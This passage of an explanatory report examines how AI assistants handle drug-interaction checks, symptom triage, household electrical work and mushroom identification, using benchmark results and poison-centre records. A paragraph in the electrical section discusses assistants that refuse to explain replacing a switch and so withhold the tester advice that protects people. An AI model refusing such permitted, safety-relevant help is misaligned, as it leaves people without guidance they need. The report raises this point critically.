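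The references also grade some drug pairs differently. In those cases, Tayeb and colleagues used the more serious grade, so some of the dangers that a model "missed" may be pairs rated acceptable in another reference. Other collections contain plain mistakes. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, criticise the DDI Corpus, a set of more than 5,000 interactions that developers have used to train and test models. The corpus lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin and taking both would double the dose of an anticoagulant.

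### Missed interactions and needless warnings

Tayeb and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on 500 simulated patients who were having a wisdom tooth removed. Each patient took some long-term medicines and was due to receive a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short course of steroids. The models graded each patient's complete list of medicines with a single letter. Three oral surgeons graded the same lists without seeing the models' answers, then settled disagreements by majority.

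DeepSeek-Chat matched the surgeons' exact letter grade most often, in 50.6% of cases. It raised no false alarms, but it missed 82% of the lists that the surgeons had graded D or X. GPT-5 caught 98.0% of those lists and wrongly flagged 43.3% of the others. Choosing a model by exact agreement would therefore have meant choosing DeepSeek-Chat, despite the dangerous lists it missed.

GPT-5 also raised many alarms about real prescriptions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave it the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey and asked for only the D and X interactions. It produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate, the hospital's reference, graded 80 of those pairs D or X and 297 B or C, and listed no interaction for the other 349.

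Some of those 349 pairs may be real dangers that UpToDate doesn't cover, but most probably aren't. GPT-5 had only the drug names, without doses or kidney tests, so it couldn't rule out a danger that depends on either. Long drug lists also lead to more false alarms. The median patient took eight drugs, which make 28 pairs, so a tool that wrongly flagged one safe pair in five would raise five or six false alarms for that patient.

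Despite all these alerts, GPT-5 also gave false reassurance, missing 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D. The paper reports a sensitivity of 69.8%, but that figure comes from patients who all had a serious interaction, and it measures how well GPT-5's D and X grades matched UpToDate's, not the share of dangerous interactions that GPT-5 caught.

Blotske and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B on progressively harder versions of the task. These models are all older or smaller than the ones behind today's main assistants. They correctly chose which of two drugs interacted with a third 82–87% of the time, and found the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs 69–80% of the time.

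In those longer lists, the models missed 20% to 26% of the grade X pairs. The interactions they missed across the lists included co-trimoxazole with spironolactone, phenytoin with apixaban, enoxaparin with alteplase (which can cause severe bleeding), and dronedarone with azithromycin (which can disturb the heart's rhythm). The prompt stated that every list contained an interaction. People who ask an assistant about their medicines don't provide that clue, so a model could miss more dangers in ordinary use than in this test.

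Models do even worse when a danger is only implied. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on simulated consultations that included 1,380 cases of drug interaction. The best model on those cases, DeepSeek-R1, was right 38% of the time.

Blotske and colleagues point out that ordinary interaction software finds every interacting pair in its own database when someone enters the drugs. An assistant that can search such a database therefore has little reason to answer from memory, but it could still help by recognising brand names and explaining the result.

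### Two tools and two ratios

Suppose people ask about 1,000 drug pairs, of which 50 are dangerous. Tool A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so it misses five dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 190 safe ones. Tool B has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, so it misses half a dangerous pair on average and wrongly flags 475 safe ones. The table uses one false alarm as the unit of loss. It includes results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Chat, calculated by applying the rates that Tayeb and colleagues found to the same 1,000 pairs.

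| Tool | Dangers missed | False alarms | Loss at 100 to 1 | Loss at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | 190 | 690 | 240 |
| Tool B | 0.5 | 475 | 525 | 480 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 411 | 511 | 421 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41 | 0 | 4,100 | 410 |
| Warn about every pair | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

Tool A is better when a false reassurance is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and Tool B is better when it is 100 times as bad. The two tools do equally well at a ratio of about 63 to 1. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Chat do equally well at a ratio of only about 10 to 1. Neither sensitivity nor specificity alone can identify the better tool, and a developer who reports a single accuracy score in effect chooses one ratio for everyone.

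The base rate matters too. If only ten of the 1,000 pairs were dangerous, Tool B would prevent fewer misses and flag more safe pairs, so it would be better than Tool A only at ratios above 330 to 1.

A "safe" verdict from DeepSeek-Chat should give a user little reassurance. The model would call 991 of the 1,000 pairs safe, including 41 of the 50 dangerous ones. A pair it called safe would have a 4.1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% before the verdict. If GPT-5 called a pair safe, the chance would be about 0.2%.

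The right ratio varies between drug questions. Someone who wonders whether to add an optional painkiller can do without it or ring a pharmacist, so a false alarm does little harm and the ratio is high. In the earlier apixaban example, the ratio was only about nine. An assistant could therefore use a stricter threshold for optional drugs than for essential ones, unless it can word the warning so that people keep taking the essential drug.

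### The same pill in a different patient

A pair of drugs, or even a single drug, can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 milligrams of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with damaged kidneys or a prescription for warfarin. The test has 5,001 scenarios, each with a prescription and a patient profile, and covers 87 common medicines. About half of the safe scenarios include something that looks worrying but is harmless, so a model can't succeed by flagging every patient with an illness.

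Claude wrote the scenarios from two drug references, and five medical students checked about a tenth of them. The table shows how some open models did before any training on the task.

| Model | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 47.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% |

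Llama Guard is a safety filter that screens what people and models write for harmful content. A prescription for ibuprofen contains no such content, even when the patient takes warfarin, so the filter let almost everything through. A developer can't assume that a filter built to stop malicious requests will also catch false reassurance.

The other models seem to trade one error for the other, since those best at catching dangers were also the most likely to flag safe prescriptions. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the untrained models' accuracy, which suggests that their answers depended mostly on the drug. Khosravi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to check the patient's details in writing before giving a verdict. Its false alarm rate fell from 47.7% to 9.7%, and the share of dangers it caught rose slightly, to 97.4%.

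That gain depends on having the patient's profile. Khosravi and colleagues supplied 20 facts about each patient, and in the Turkish hospital an intensive-care doctor and a pharmacist verified every medication list. A person typing a question at home may not think to mention an antacid, a herbal remedy or last week's antibiotic.

Suppose the person leaves out one of the two drugs in one in five of the 1,000 questions, and the tool then gives no warning. Even a perfect tool would miss 10 of the 50 dangerous pairs. At 100 to 1, the total loss is 1,552 with Tool A and 1,420 with Tool B. If the assistant first asks "What else do you take, including anything without a prescription?" and this halves the omissions, the loss with Tool B falls to about 970. In this example, asking the question reduces the loss more than three times as much as switching from Tool A to Tool B.

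### Sending an emergency home

When someone asks about symptoms, the assistant has to judge how urgently they need help. Under-triage is a form of false reassurance in which someone is advised to wait longer than is safe, and over-triage is a form of false alarm in which they are sent for help sooner than they need it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of it, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. The researchers ran every case in 16 versions, changing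 details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers.

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. The tool did well on the cases in between. It needed to get better at telling serious cases from minor ones, because making it more cautious overall would send even more people with minor complaints to a doctor.

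Mount Sinai adds that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well. Its failures came in cases where the patient was getting worse. In one, its explanation described early signs of respiratory failure in a patient with asthma, but its advice, which the patient would have acted on, was still to wait.

The test also examined whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis line number to people at high risk of suicide, as it was meant to. The number appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone had described a specific plan. Counting referrals would not have revealed this, because the problem was who received them.

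Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 answers to only four written cases. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. The test therefore gives good reason to worry about asthma attacks, but it can't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

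### How the form of the answer changes the score

An OpenAI spokesperson said the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The company has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The second point is a weak defence, because a person who asks whether to go to hospital can get a deadly answer that contains no diagnosis or treatment.

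The first point is stronger. The researchers had told ChatGPT Health to choose one letter, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether those rules affected the answers. They gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original prompts, then rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models either answer freely or pick a letter.

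With the original prompts, the six models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions of the cases. The next table shows how many of 12 answers to each emergency sent the patient to the emergency department immediately. Two language models graded the free answers, and a range means the two disagreed.

| Emergency | Original prompt, one letter | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
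|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

OpenAI was right that the format matters, but the models performed worse in a more natural format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation improved the models' performance, and they withdrew that claim after this experiment. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so its results in ordinary conversation could differ.

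The free answers themselves make the 50% less alarming. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models generally told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers rated 20 as safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once.

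Forcing a model to answer with a letter can also produce the opposite error. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in words. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter four times and recommended emergency care in words all 25 times. Both Claude models in that comparison recommended emergency care every time in either format. As with the mushroom apps that display only a species name, a health app that shows users one letter or colour could give worse advice than the model behind it.

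### Advice that depends on a check at home

In the replication, 60% of the free answers made going to hospital depend on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading or whether the tightness returned within four hours. This kind of hedge is more useful than "probably fine, but be careful" because it tells the patient what to do in each case, but it relies on the patient to carry out the check.

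Suppose 100 people with diabetes report these symptoms, 30 of them have ketoacidosis, and all of them own a meter that gives the right answer. If the assistant says "go now" and everyone obeys, 70 people make a needless trip. If it says "test yourself, and go if the reading is high", nobody does, but if one in ten people stays at home without testing, three people with ketoacidosis go untreated. The advice to test first is better only if a missed emergency is less than about 23 times as bad as a needless trip.

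If the delay raised a patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, the loss would be $141,000 at the official value of a statistical life used earlier. The ratio of that loss to the $3,000 cost of a needless hospital visit is 47 to 1, so "go now" would be the better answer. If the chance of ketoacidosis were 5% instead of 30%, the conditional advice would be better at any ratio below 190 to 1. A scoring scheme that always treats conditional advice as under-triage, or never does, will be wrong for some of these patients.

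The models were also more likely to under-triage when the patient gave only symptoms. Among the free answers outside the acceptable range, the graders recorded 34 cases of under-triage and 76 of over-triage when the patient supplied test results or measurements, and 103 and 94 when the patient did not. Some of that shift is reasonable, since symptoms alone are weaker evidence of an emergency than an alarming blood test. But people at home usually have only symptoms to report, so a test that includes laboratory results will make an assistant look safer than it is for them.

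Even the cases without test results were unusually complete, with exact durations and the number of times the patient had used an inhaler, which someone short of breath may not think to type. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model's accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information, partly because they left things out.

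A model can recover a missing detail only if it asks and the test lets someone reply. About 37% of the free answers in the replication included at least one direct question to the patient, but the test ended there. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing models in conversations with scripted replies and scoring their final advice. The same method would suit drug questions. The script could reveal the spironolactone only if the model asked what else the person was taking, and a model that never asked would call the antibiotic safe.

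## Electrical work, where a check can catch a wrong answer

Someone who hears from an assistant that a wire is dead can test it before touching it, whereas nobody can check at home whether an antibiotic is safe to take with spironolactone. If the assistant named the wrong circuit breaker, a working tester will show the mistake before the person is hurt. A wrong answer about wiring can kill within seconds, but the assistant can give its answer together with a way to check it, which it can't do for questions about mushrooms.

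### How household current kills

An electric current through the chest can make the heart's muscle fibres contract out of step, a condition called ventricular fibrillation, and blood stops flowing. The danger depends on the current's path, size and duration. About 100 milliamps across the chest for a couple of seconds can be enough to cause fibrillation, according to SafetyNow's *Seven Statistics on Electrical Hazards*. Linja-aho (2020), in *Fatal electrical accidents in Finland 1980–2019*, gives a range of 50 to 150 milliamps for a continuous current, but cautions that there is no hard limit because people vary.

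Mains electricity easily supplies that much. If a person's hand-to-hand resistance is 1,500 ohms, a plausible figure for dry skin, 230 volts drives about 150 milliamps through the chest. An ordinary circuit breaker won't stop it, because breakers protect cables from overheating, and even a small one for lighting stays on at 6,000 milliamps.

A residual-current device (RCD), which Americans call a ground-fault circuit interrupter, protects people by comparing the current leaving on the live wire with the current returning on the neutral wire. A difference means some current is leaking to earth, perhaps through a person. If the leak exceeds a set limit, usually 30 milliamps in Europe and about 5 in American homes, the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second. Linja-aho describes a Finnish child who died in 1996 after touching a faulty lamp and a radiator at the same time. An RCD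 would have cut the power. RCDs might have prevented 37% of the 157 electrical deaths in the Finnish safety authority's records for 1980 to 2019.

An RCD limits how long a shock lasts, but the person still feels it and may fall off a ladder. It also gives no protection if the current flows through the body only from live to neutral, because as much current returns as left. In 2002 a Finnish pensioner died after gripping a homemade rodent repeller, two screwdrivers wired to the live and neutral sides of a plug. If the current flowed only between the screwdrivers, an RCD would not have cut the power. Many older homes also lack RCDs on some circuits. Finland has required them for new domestic lighting circuits only since 2017.

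Unplugging an appliance cuts off the supply but doesn't remove the energy already stored inside. A microwave oven contains a capacitor, a component that stores charge, at a couple of thousand volts. It can stay charged after the oven is unplugged if the resistor that should drain it has failed. Being unplugged is therefore a good reason to call a table lamp safe, but not a microwave with its cover off.

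### Replacing a light switch

An assistant explaining how to replace a light switch could get several things wrong, and a tester would catch most of them.

| Wrong answer | What may still be live | What catches the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn the switch off before you open it" | The wire that feeds the switch | Testing at the switch |
| "It's the breaker marked 'upstairs lights'" | Every wire, if the label is wrong | Testing at the switch |
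| "The blue wire is neutral, so it's harmless" | The blue wire, which electricians often use as a live wire in switch cables | Testing every wire, whatever its colour |
| "One breaker is enough" (the box contains two circuits) | The wires of the second circuit | Testing every wire in the box |
| "The neutral is dead once the breaker is off" (two circuits share it) | The neutral, after someone disconnects it | Turning off the whole house |

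Wrong labels are not uncommon, according to Power and Cables' *Proving Dead To Keep You Safe*. Voltimum describes an engineer who died while working on a circuit labelled as not in use. He had no equipment to prove that the circuit was dead, and a court fined his employer £300,000.

A tester can miss the danger in a shared neutral. While its connections are intact, the neutral wire stays close to earth voltage and the tester shows nothing, even if a lamp on the other circuit is sending current through the wire. When someone pulls the joint apart, the side still connected to the lamp rises to mains voltage. Turning off the main switch prevents this, unless the house has another source of power such as a battery.

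HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises doing all electrical work with the system dead wherever possible. Electricians make sure the system is dead by following a fixed sequence called safe isolation. The version below draws on SparkyFacts' *Safe Isolation Procedure*, *Lockout tagout and safe isolation* and TLC Direct's *12 Easy steps to safe isolation*.

1. Isolate the circuit by switching it off at the breaker or main switch.
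2. Lock the breaker or switch in the off position, attach a warning label and keep the key.
3. Test the tester on a source known to be live, or on a proving unit, a device that supplies a test voltage.
4. Test the circuit, including all the live, neutral and earth wires.
5. Test the tester again on the same source.

The last step matters because a broken tester and a dead wire give the same reading. TLC Direct adds that anyone who leaves the job should test again when they come back. Someone who has turned off the whole house has no live socket left for step 5, so they need a proving unit.

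The type of tester matters too. *Lockout tagout and safe isolation* recommends a test lamp or a two-pole tester, which touches two conductors at once. Professional Electrician's *Safe isolation procedures*, an article from a company that makes testers, explains that a multimeter set to the wrong range can read zero on a live wire. Pen-shaped detectors that sense voltage without contact can find live cables but can't reliably prove that a cable is dead.

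A good answer would start by asking where the person lives and whether they have a suitable tester and a way to check that it works. If they don't, the assistant should suggest an electrician. If they do, it can give the five steps, then tell them to photograph the old connections, move the wires across one at a time without relying on their colours, and put the cover back before restoring the power. It should also tell them to stop if the tester shows any voltage or the wiring doesn't match the description.

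The location matters because the law varies. Doing your own electrical work is illegal in the Australian state of Victoria, according to *Electrical DDIY* by the state regulator, Energy Safe Victoria. In England and Wales, people can generally replace a switch themselves, but a registered electrician must do or sign off riskier work such as a new circuit, as Education Authority Northern Ireland's *Electrical Safety* explains. In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may replace the plug on an extension cord, but a chatbot run by the Australian hardware chain Bunnings gave a customer there six steps for doing it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

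### What the test is worth

Suppose 10,000 people follow an assistant's instructions for replacing a switch, and it directs 500 of them to the wrong breaker. If nobody tests the wires, all 500 could get a shock. If nine in ten people test, and the test catches the mistake 99% of the time, about 55 still could, including the 50 who skipped the test. Persuading half of those 50 to test would spare about 25 people. Reducing the assistant's error rate from 5% to 4% would spare only 11.

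Even trained people skip the voltage test. In 2009, a team of Finnish electricians assumed that a switch had disconnected a transformer, but one of the switch's three contacts had stuck. They didn't measure the voltage, and one of them died. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* of ESTI, the Swiss electrical inspectorate, reports that disregard for the basic safety rules is the main cause of the accidents ESTI investigates, and that time pressure adds to the risk. An assistant should therefore make the test a condition of starting work, because people may not read a list of tips at the end until they have already started.

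The test measures the danger directly, takes seconds and comes before anyone touches the wire, so an assistant's mistake about a breaker is usually recoverable. A forager has no such test, so a mistake about a death cap usually isn't recoverable once the forager has eaten the mushroom.

An assistant that refuses to explain how to replace a switch also withholds how to test that the power is off, the part most likely to save someone who will do the job anyway. In a survey described in Professional Electrician's *NICEIC finds that almost one in three people risk safety*, 30% of UK adults had tried electrical work at home, although 89% agreed that some of it could be dangerous.

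Safety organisations generally recommend leaving the work to professionals. Electrical Safety First's *Advice for DIYers* extends this to any electrical repair, and Ontario's Electrical Safety Authority tells people never to take apart or rewire an appliance. This is the safest advice for someone who will follow it, and it is also right for jobs where a test can't remove the danger. One example is fractal wood burning, which uses high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood, often with parts taken from a microwave oven. The voltage has to be on for the craft to work, and an RCD on the household supply doesn't protect someone who touches the output of the oven's transformer. An assistant should decline to explain how to build the equipment, and it should say why.

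### Deaths from amateur work

Official figures rarely separate amateur electrical work from other accidents, but the Finnish records do. Linja-aho's counts by decade add up to 42 deaths from illegal do-it-yourself installations and devices, more than a quarter of the total. There were 24 such deaths in the 1980s and five in the 2010s. The paper's table prints 28 instead of 42 because three of its totals are in the wrong rows.

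Many of those deaths happened after the amateur had finished. A typical mistake was to connect a socket's earth contact to the live wire, which put 230 volts on the metal case of any earthed appliance plugged into it. In 2015 a plumber died while using a tool plugged into such a socket in a bathroom. In another case a young man touched the pole of a caravan. Checking that the wires are dead before starting can't catch this mistake, which becomes dangerous only when the power comes back on. TLC Direct's sheet therefore calls for further tests after the work, both before and after restoring the power. A homeowner replacing a socket may not have the equipment for them, and the person at risk could be a later visitor who never asked the assistant anything.

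The US figures are larger but less specific. Hanway, Massie and Seebruck (2023), in *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products*, estimate about 100 deaths a year outside work from 2018 to 2020. The death certificates that named a product between 2011 and 2020 include 66 deaths involving appliances, 65 involving fractal wood burning, 33 involving wiring, and 16 involving electrical boxes or outlets. These counts don't show how many of the people were attempting a repair. According to *Are people being electrocuted by common consumer goods?* (2018), repair was the most common scenario for deaths involving large and small appliances in an earlier report covering 2004 to 2013. Together, those two groups accounted for 128 deaths.

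None of these sources shows how many people did electrical work safely, so the risk per job can't be calculated from them. Linja-aho also leaves out deaths in fires caused by electricity, which bad wiring can start when a loose connection overheats months later.

### Tests of language models

The evidence on how well AI assistants answer electrical questions is very thin. There appears to be no published test of their advice on household wiring, so nobody knows how often they name the wrong breaker or fail to mention using a tester. Electrical Contractor's *A.I. and electrical safety* offers a single anecdote, in which an expert had an AI program write about testing a transformer and the result would have seemed authoritative to a beginner but not to someone who knew the subject.

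The test closest to home repair covers phones, computers and lost data. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 991 questions from Reddit. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote reference answers, and another AI model judged whether each response was correct, complete, practical and safe. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but all the models made substantial errors. They did poorly on battery safety and often recommended risky recovery steps before the user had secured the data. Phone repair was the hardest and most safety-sensitive subject, and answers were consistently worse in Bangla than in English.

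*ElecSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested electrical judgments directly, but on the small circuit boards that hobbyists program. For example, 9 volts is fine for an Arduino Due's power input but too much for an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010's. Six small open models had to label each proposed action safe, hazardous or impossible to determine. A program that always answered "hazardous" would have scored 48%. Without the board's rules, 10 of the models' 12 scores were lower than that. Supplying the rules raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points, and the best score was 69.5%.

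Even with the rules, the models were unreliable when the question left out a decisive fact, which is when they should have said they couldn't tell. Of 216 explanations that Yang and colleagues audited, only 29 applied the rules correctly. Larger models would probably do better. A mistake on one of these boards is also more likely to ruin the board than to kill its owner.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on laboratory safety, which is a more distant substitute for electrical work. It gave 19 models 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. GPT-4o scored 86.55% on the text-only questions, but even the best models did worse on electrical safety than on most other topics. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario, none scored above 70%. On average, they covered 70.31% of the common hazards but only 52.91% of the ways someone might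 do the work improperly. A similar answer about a light switch would mention that electricity can kill but omit the risk that people trust the label on the breaker.

One common error was to focus on the most dramatic danger. Asked about heating flammable solvents, GPT-4o repeatedly warned about fire but left out burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. Longer lists also tended to score better. GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o until Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards. Scoring that rewards long lists could favour an assistant that buries "test the wires" among 15 other warnings.

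Giving the laboratory models extra safety documents usually lowered their scores, but the circuit-board models improved when they had the rules for the specific board. Zhou and colleagues suspect that general material distracted the models from details in the scenario. For a light switch, a photograph of the open box might likewise help more than a general safety manual, but the person should take the photograph only after testing that the wires are dead.

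A test of household electrical advice would also have to credit answers that tell the person to test the wires before touching them. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that labels home-repair advice safe or unsafe, with a third label for degenerate answers. A refusal would presumably be labeled safe because it contains no dangerous advice, even if the person then opened the switch without using a tester. A better test could include a mislabeled breaker in each scenario and record whether someone following the answer would discover the error before touching a wire.

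## What poison centres, case reports and courts have recorded

Tests of AI assistants show what the software answers, but not what happens to people who act on the answers. Poison centres, hospitals, journalists and courts hear about those consequences. Their records show fairly well how much harm a poisonous mushroom does on average, but much less well how often an AI answer led someone to eat one.

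### How many people mushrooms poison

US poison centres logged 133,700 mushroom exposures from 1999 to 2016, an average of 7,428 a year, according to *Mushroom poisoning epidemiology in the United States* (2018). About 704 of the exposures caused major harm and 52 were fatal. *Health Care Utilization and Outcomes Associated with Accidental Poisonous Mushroom Ingestions* (Gold, Kiernan and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar annual figure of about 7,500. Some later accounts get the period of the 2018 study wrong. Food Safety News' *Misidentification increases risk of poisoning as mushroom hunters head out to forage* (2022) counts it as 28 years, and *Mushrooming Risk*, a report on AI and foraging by the consumer group Public Citizen, extends it to 2019. The study's total and annual average fit only an 18-year period.

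An exposure doesn't always cause illness, and 86% of the US cases caused no harm or only minor harm. Children under six account for 62% of the cases, and many of them were probably toddlers who had put a piece of mushroom from the lawn in their mouths.

*Surveillance nationale des intoxications alimentaires par des champignons* (Sinno-Tellier, Bruneau and colleagues, 2019), the first long national study in France, found 10,625 cases of mushroom poisoning from 2010 to 2017, according to a summary in Le Quotidien du Médecin. Of these, 239 were severe and 22 people died. That is about one death in 480 cases, compared with one in 2,600 in the United States, but much of the gap is probably because France's seasonal counts include only people with symptoms.

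The French figures help set the cost ratio for a mushroom that might be poisonous in some unknown way. Death cap poisoning kills 10% or more of the people affected, while the average French mushroom poisoning kills about 0.2%. With the same value of a statistical life as before and a $20 meal, false reassurance about an average poisonous mushroom is about 1,460 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 70,500 times for a death cap. The lower ratio gives a reassurance threshold of about 0.07%, which is still stricter than any identification app has been shown to meet. This ratio counts only deaths, and an assistant should use the higher one whenever a death cap is among the likely look-alikes.

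Deaths from mushroom poisoning are rare in most national records. Fungi Magazine puts the total for the United States and Canada at fewer than four a year, and says it has stayed steady while many more people have taken up foraging. *Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology* gives 50 to 100 a year for Europe. In China, *Clinical characteristics in Russula subnigricans poisoning* cites an official count of 588 incidents and 13 deaths from a 2024 report. Whitworth (2026), in *China records spike in mushroom poisoning cases*, reports that the number of Chinese patients rose to more than 2,100 in 2025, the highest in six years, but deaths were the lowest in that period. Experts attributed the low number of deaths to greater public awareness and better, faster treatment. If AI answers are causing more deaths in China, the national total doesn't yet show it.

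Even the mushroom species in these records is often a guess. The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology's *Question of the Day* (2020) describes a review of 148 US cases in which doctors suspected the group of toxins that includes those in death caps. A mycologist had identified the mushroom in only 25 cases, and confirmed the doctors' suspicion in 20 of those 25.

### Whether AI caused the French rise in 2026

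France's food safety agency, ANSES, advises foragers in *Mushroom picking* (2025) not to rely on recognition apps. In September 2026, two South Korean agencies extended the warning to generative AI. According to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*, an AI-written summary of news reports, only 17% of the country's native mushroom species are confirmed as edible. "Edible" is therefore a poor guess for an unfamiliar species, though the other 83% aren't necessarily poisonous.

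French toxicologists suspect that a rise in mushroom poisonings is due to people using AI to identify species, writes Yang (2026) in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*. The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, up from 74 a year earlier, according to Leduc (2026) in *Cueillette de champignons*. The head of the centre, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using apps altogether to decide whether the mushrooms they have picked are safe to eat. Leduc's headline blames AI, but the article doesn't say how many of the 211 people had used it.

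Earlier French seasons make the explanation less convincing. The table comes from ANSES's *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023).

| Year | Cases, July–December | September | October | Severe cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 607 | 38 | 271 | 11 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1,386 | 493 | 529 | 41 | 2 |
| 2018 | 1,125 | 221 | 293 | 24 | 1 |
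| 2019 | 2,025 | 124 | 1,157 | 27 | 3 |
| 2020 | 1,365 | 195 | 764 | 34 | 5 |
| 2021 | 1,340 | 132 | 603 | 41 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1,923 | 380 | 1,018 | 37 | 2 |

October cases almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so a tripling in one region does not need a new cause. Leduc reports nearly 500 cases nationally in September 2026, about the same as in September 2017. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) puts the count from the start of September to 21 October at 700. In 2022 the centres had recorded more than 800 by the middle of October. Sinno-Tellier and colleagues thought the weather, which determines how many mushrooms there are to pick, explained the yearly changes better than public warnings did.

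A better way to look for an effect of AI is to ask the people who fell ill how the forager identified the mushrooms. French poison centres began doing this systematically in 2022, as part of a questionnaire, and had answers for 660 meals of picked mushrooms.

| How the forager checked the harvest | Meals that made someone ill |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 494 |
| Another person | 79 |
| A pharmacist | 31 |
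| A book | 26 |
| A smartphone app | 19 |
| A mycologist from an association | 14 |
| The internet | 10 |

The 19 meals checked with an app made 30 people ill, compared with six people in 2021. Some of that increase may have arisen because the centres asked about app use more carefully. They introduced the questionnaire in mid-October 2022 and then reread the season's earlier files to fill it in.

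In most of the 19 meals, it isn't clear that the app was wrong. For nine, nobody recorded what the app had answered or what the mushrooms really were. An expert could compare the app's answer with the real species in only three. In two of those, the app had confused an edible species with a poisonous one. In the third, it had correctly identified a clouded agaric, which is edible only when well cooked. In five other meals, experts identified the mushrooms from photographs but didn't know the app's answer. Three of those five contained poisonous species, including death caps in one.

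Even a correctly identified edible mushroom can make people ill if it is old or undercooked. Of the 377 harvests that experts could identify from photographs, 202 contained only edible species. Separately, 94 of the season's meals included raw mushrooms. An assistant that identifies an edible mushroom should also explain how to cook it and what a spoiled one looks like.

### Needless calls to poison centres

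The same French poison centres that blame AI for false reassurance about mushrooms also blame it for frightening people about harmless food. In Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, staff describe calls about a yoghurt one day past its date and a salad that had contained a slug. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, dates the surge in calls to 23 July, when Google introduced AI Overviews in France. The increase at his centre has since reached 100% or more.

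Langrand says that in at least half of the calls, people mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar service. Some apologise for ringing about something that seems trivial, and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the mushroom counts, because the callers themselves say why they rang. But the proportion is an overworked doctor's estimate, not a tally. Also, Google's change was national, yet calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse and 78% in Marseille.

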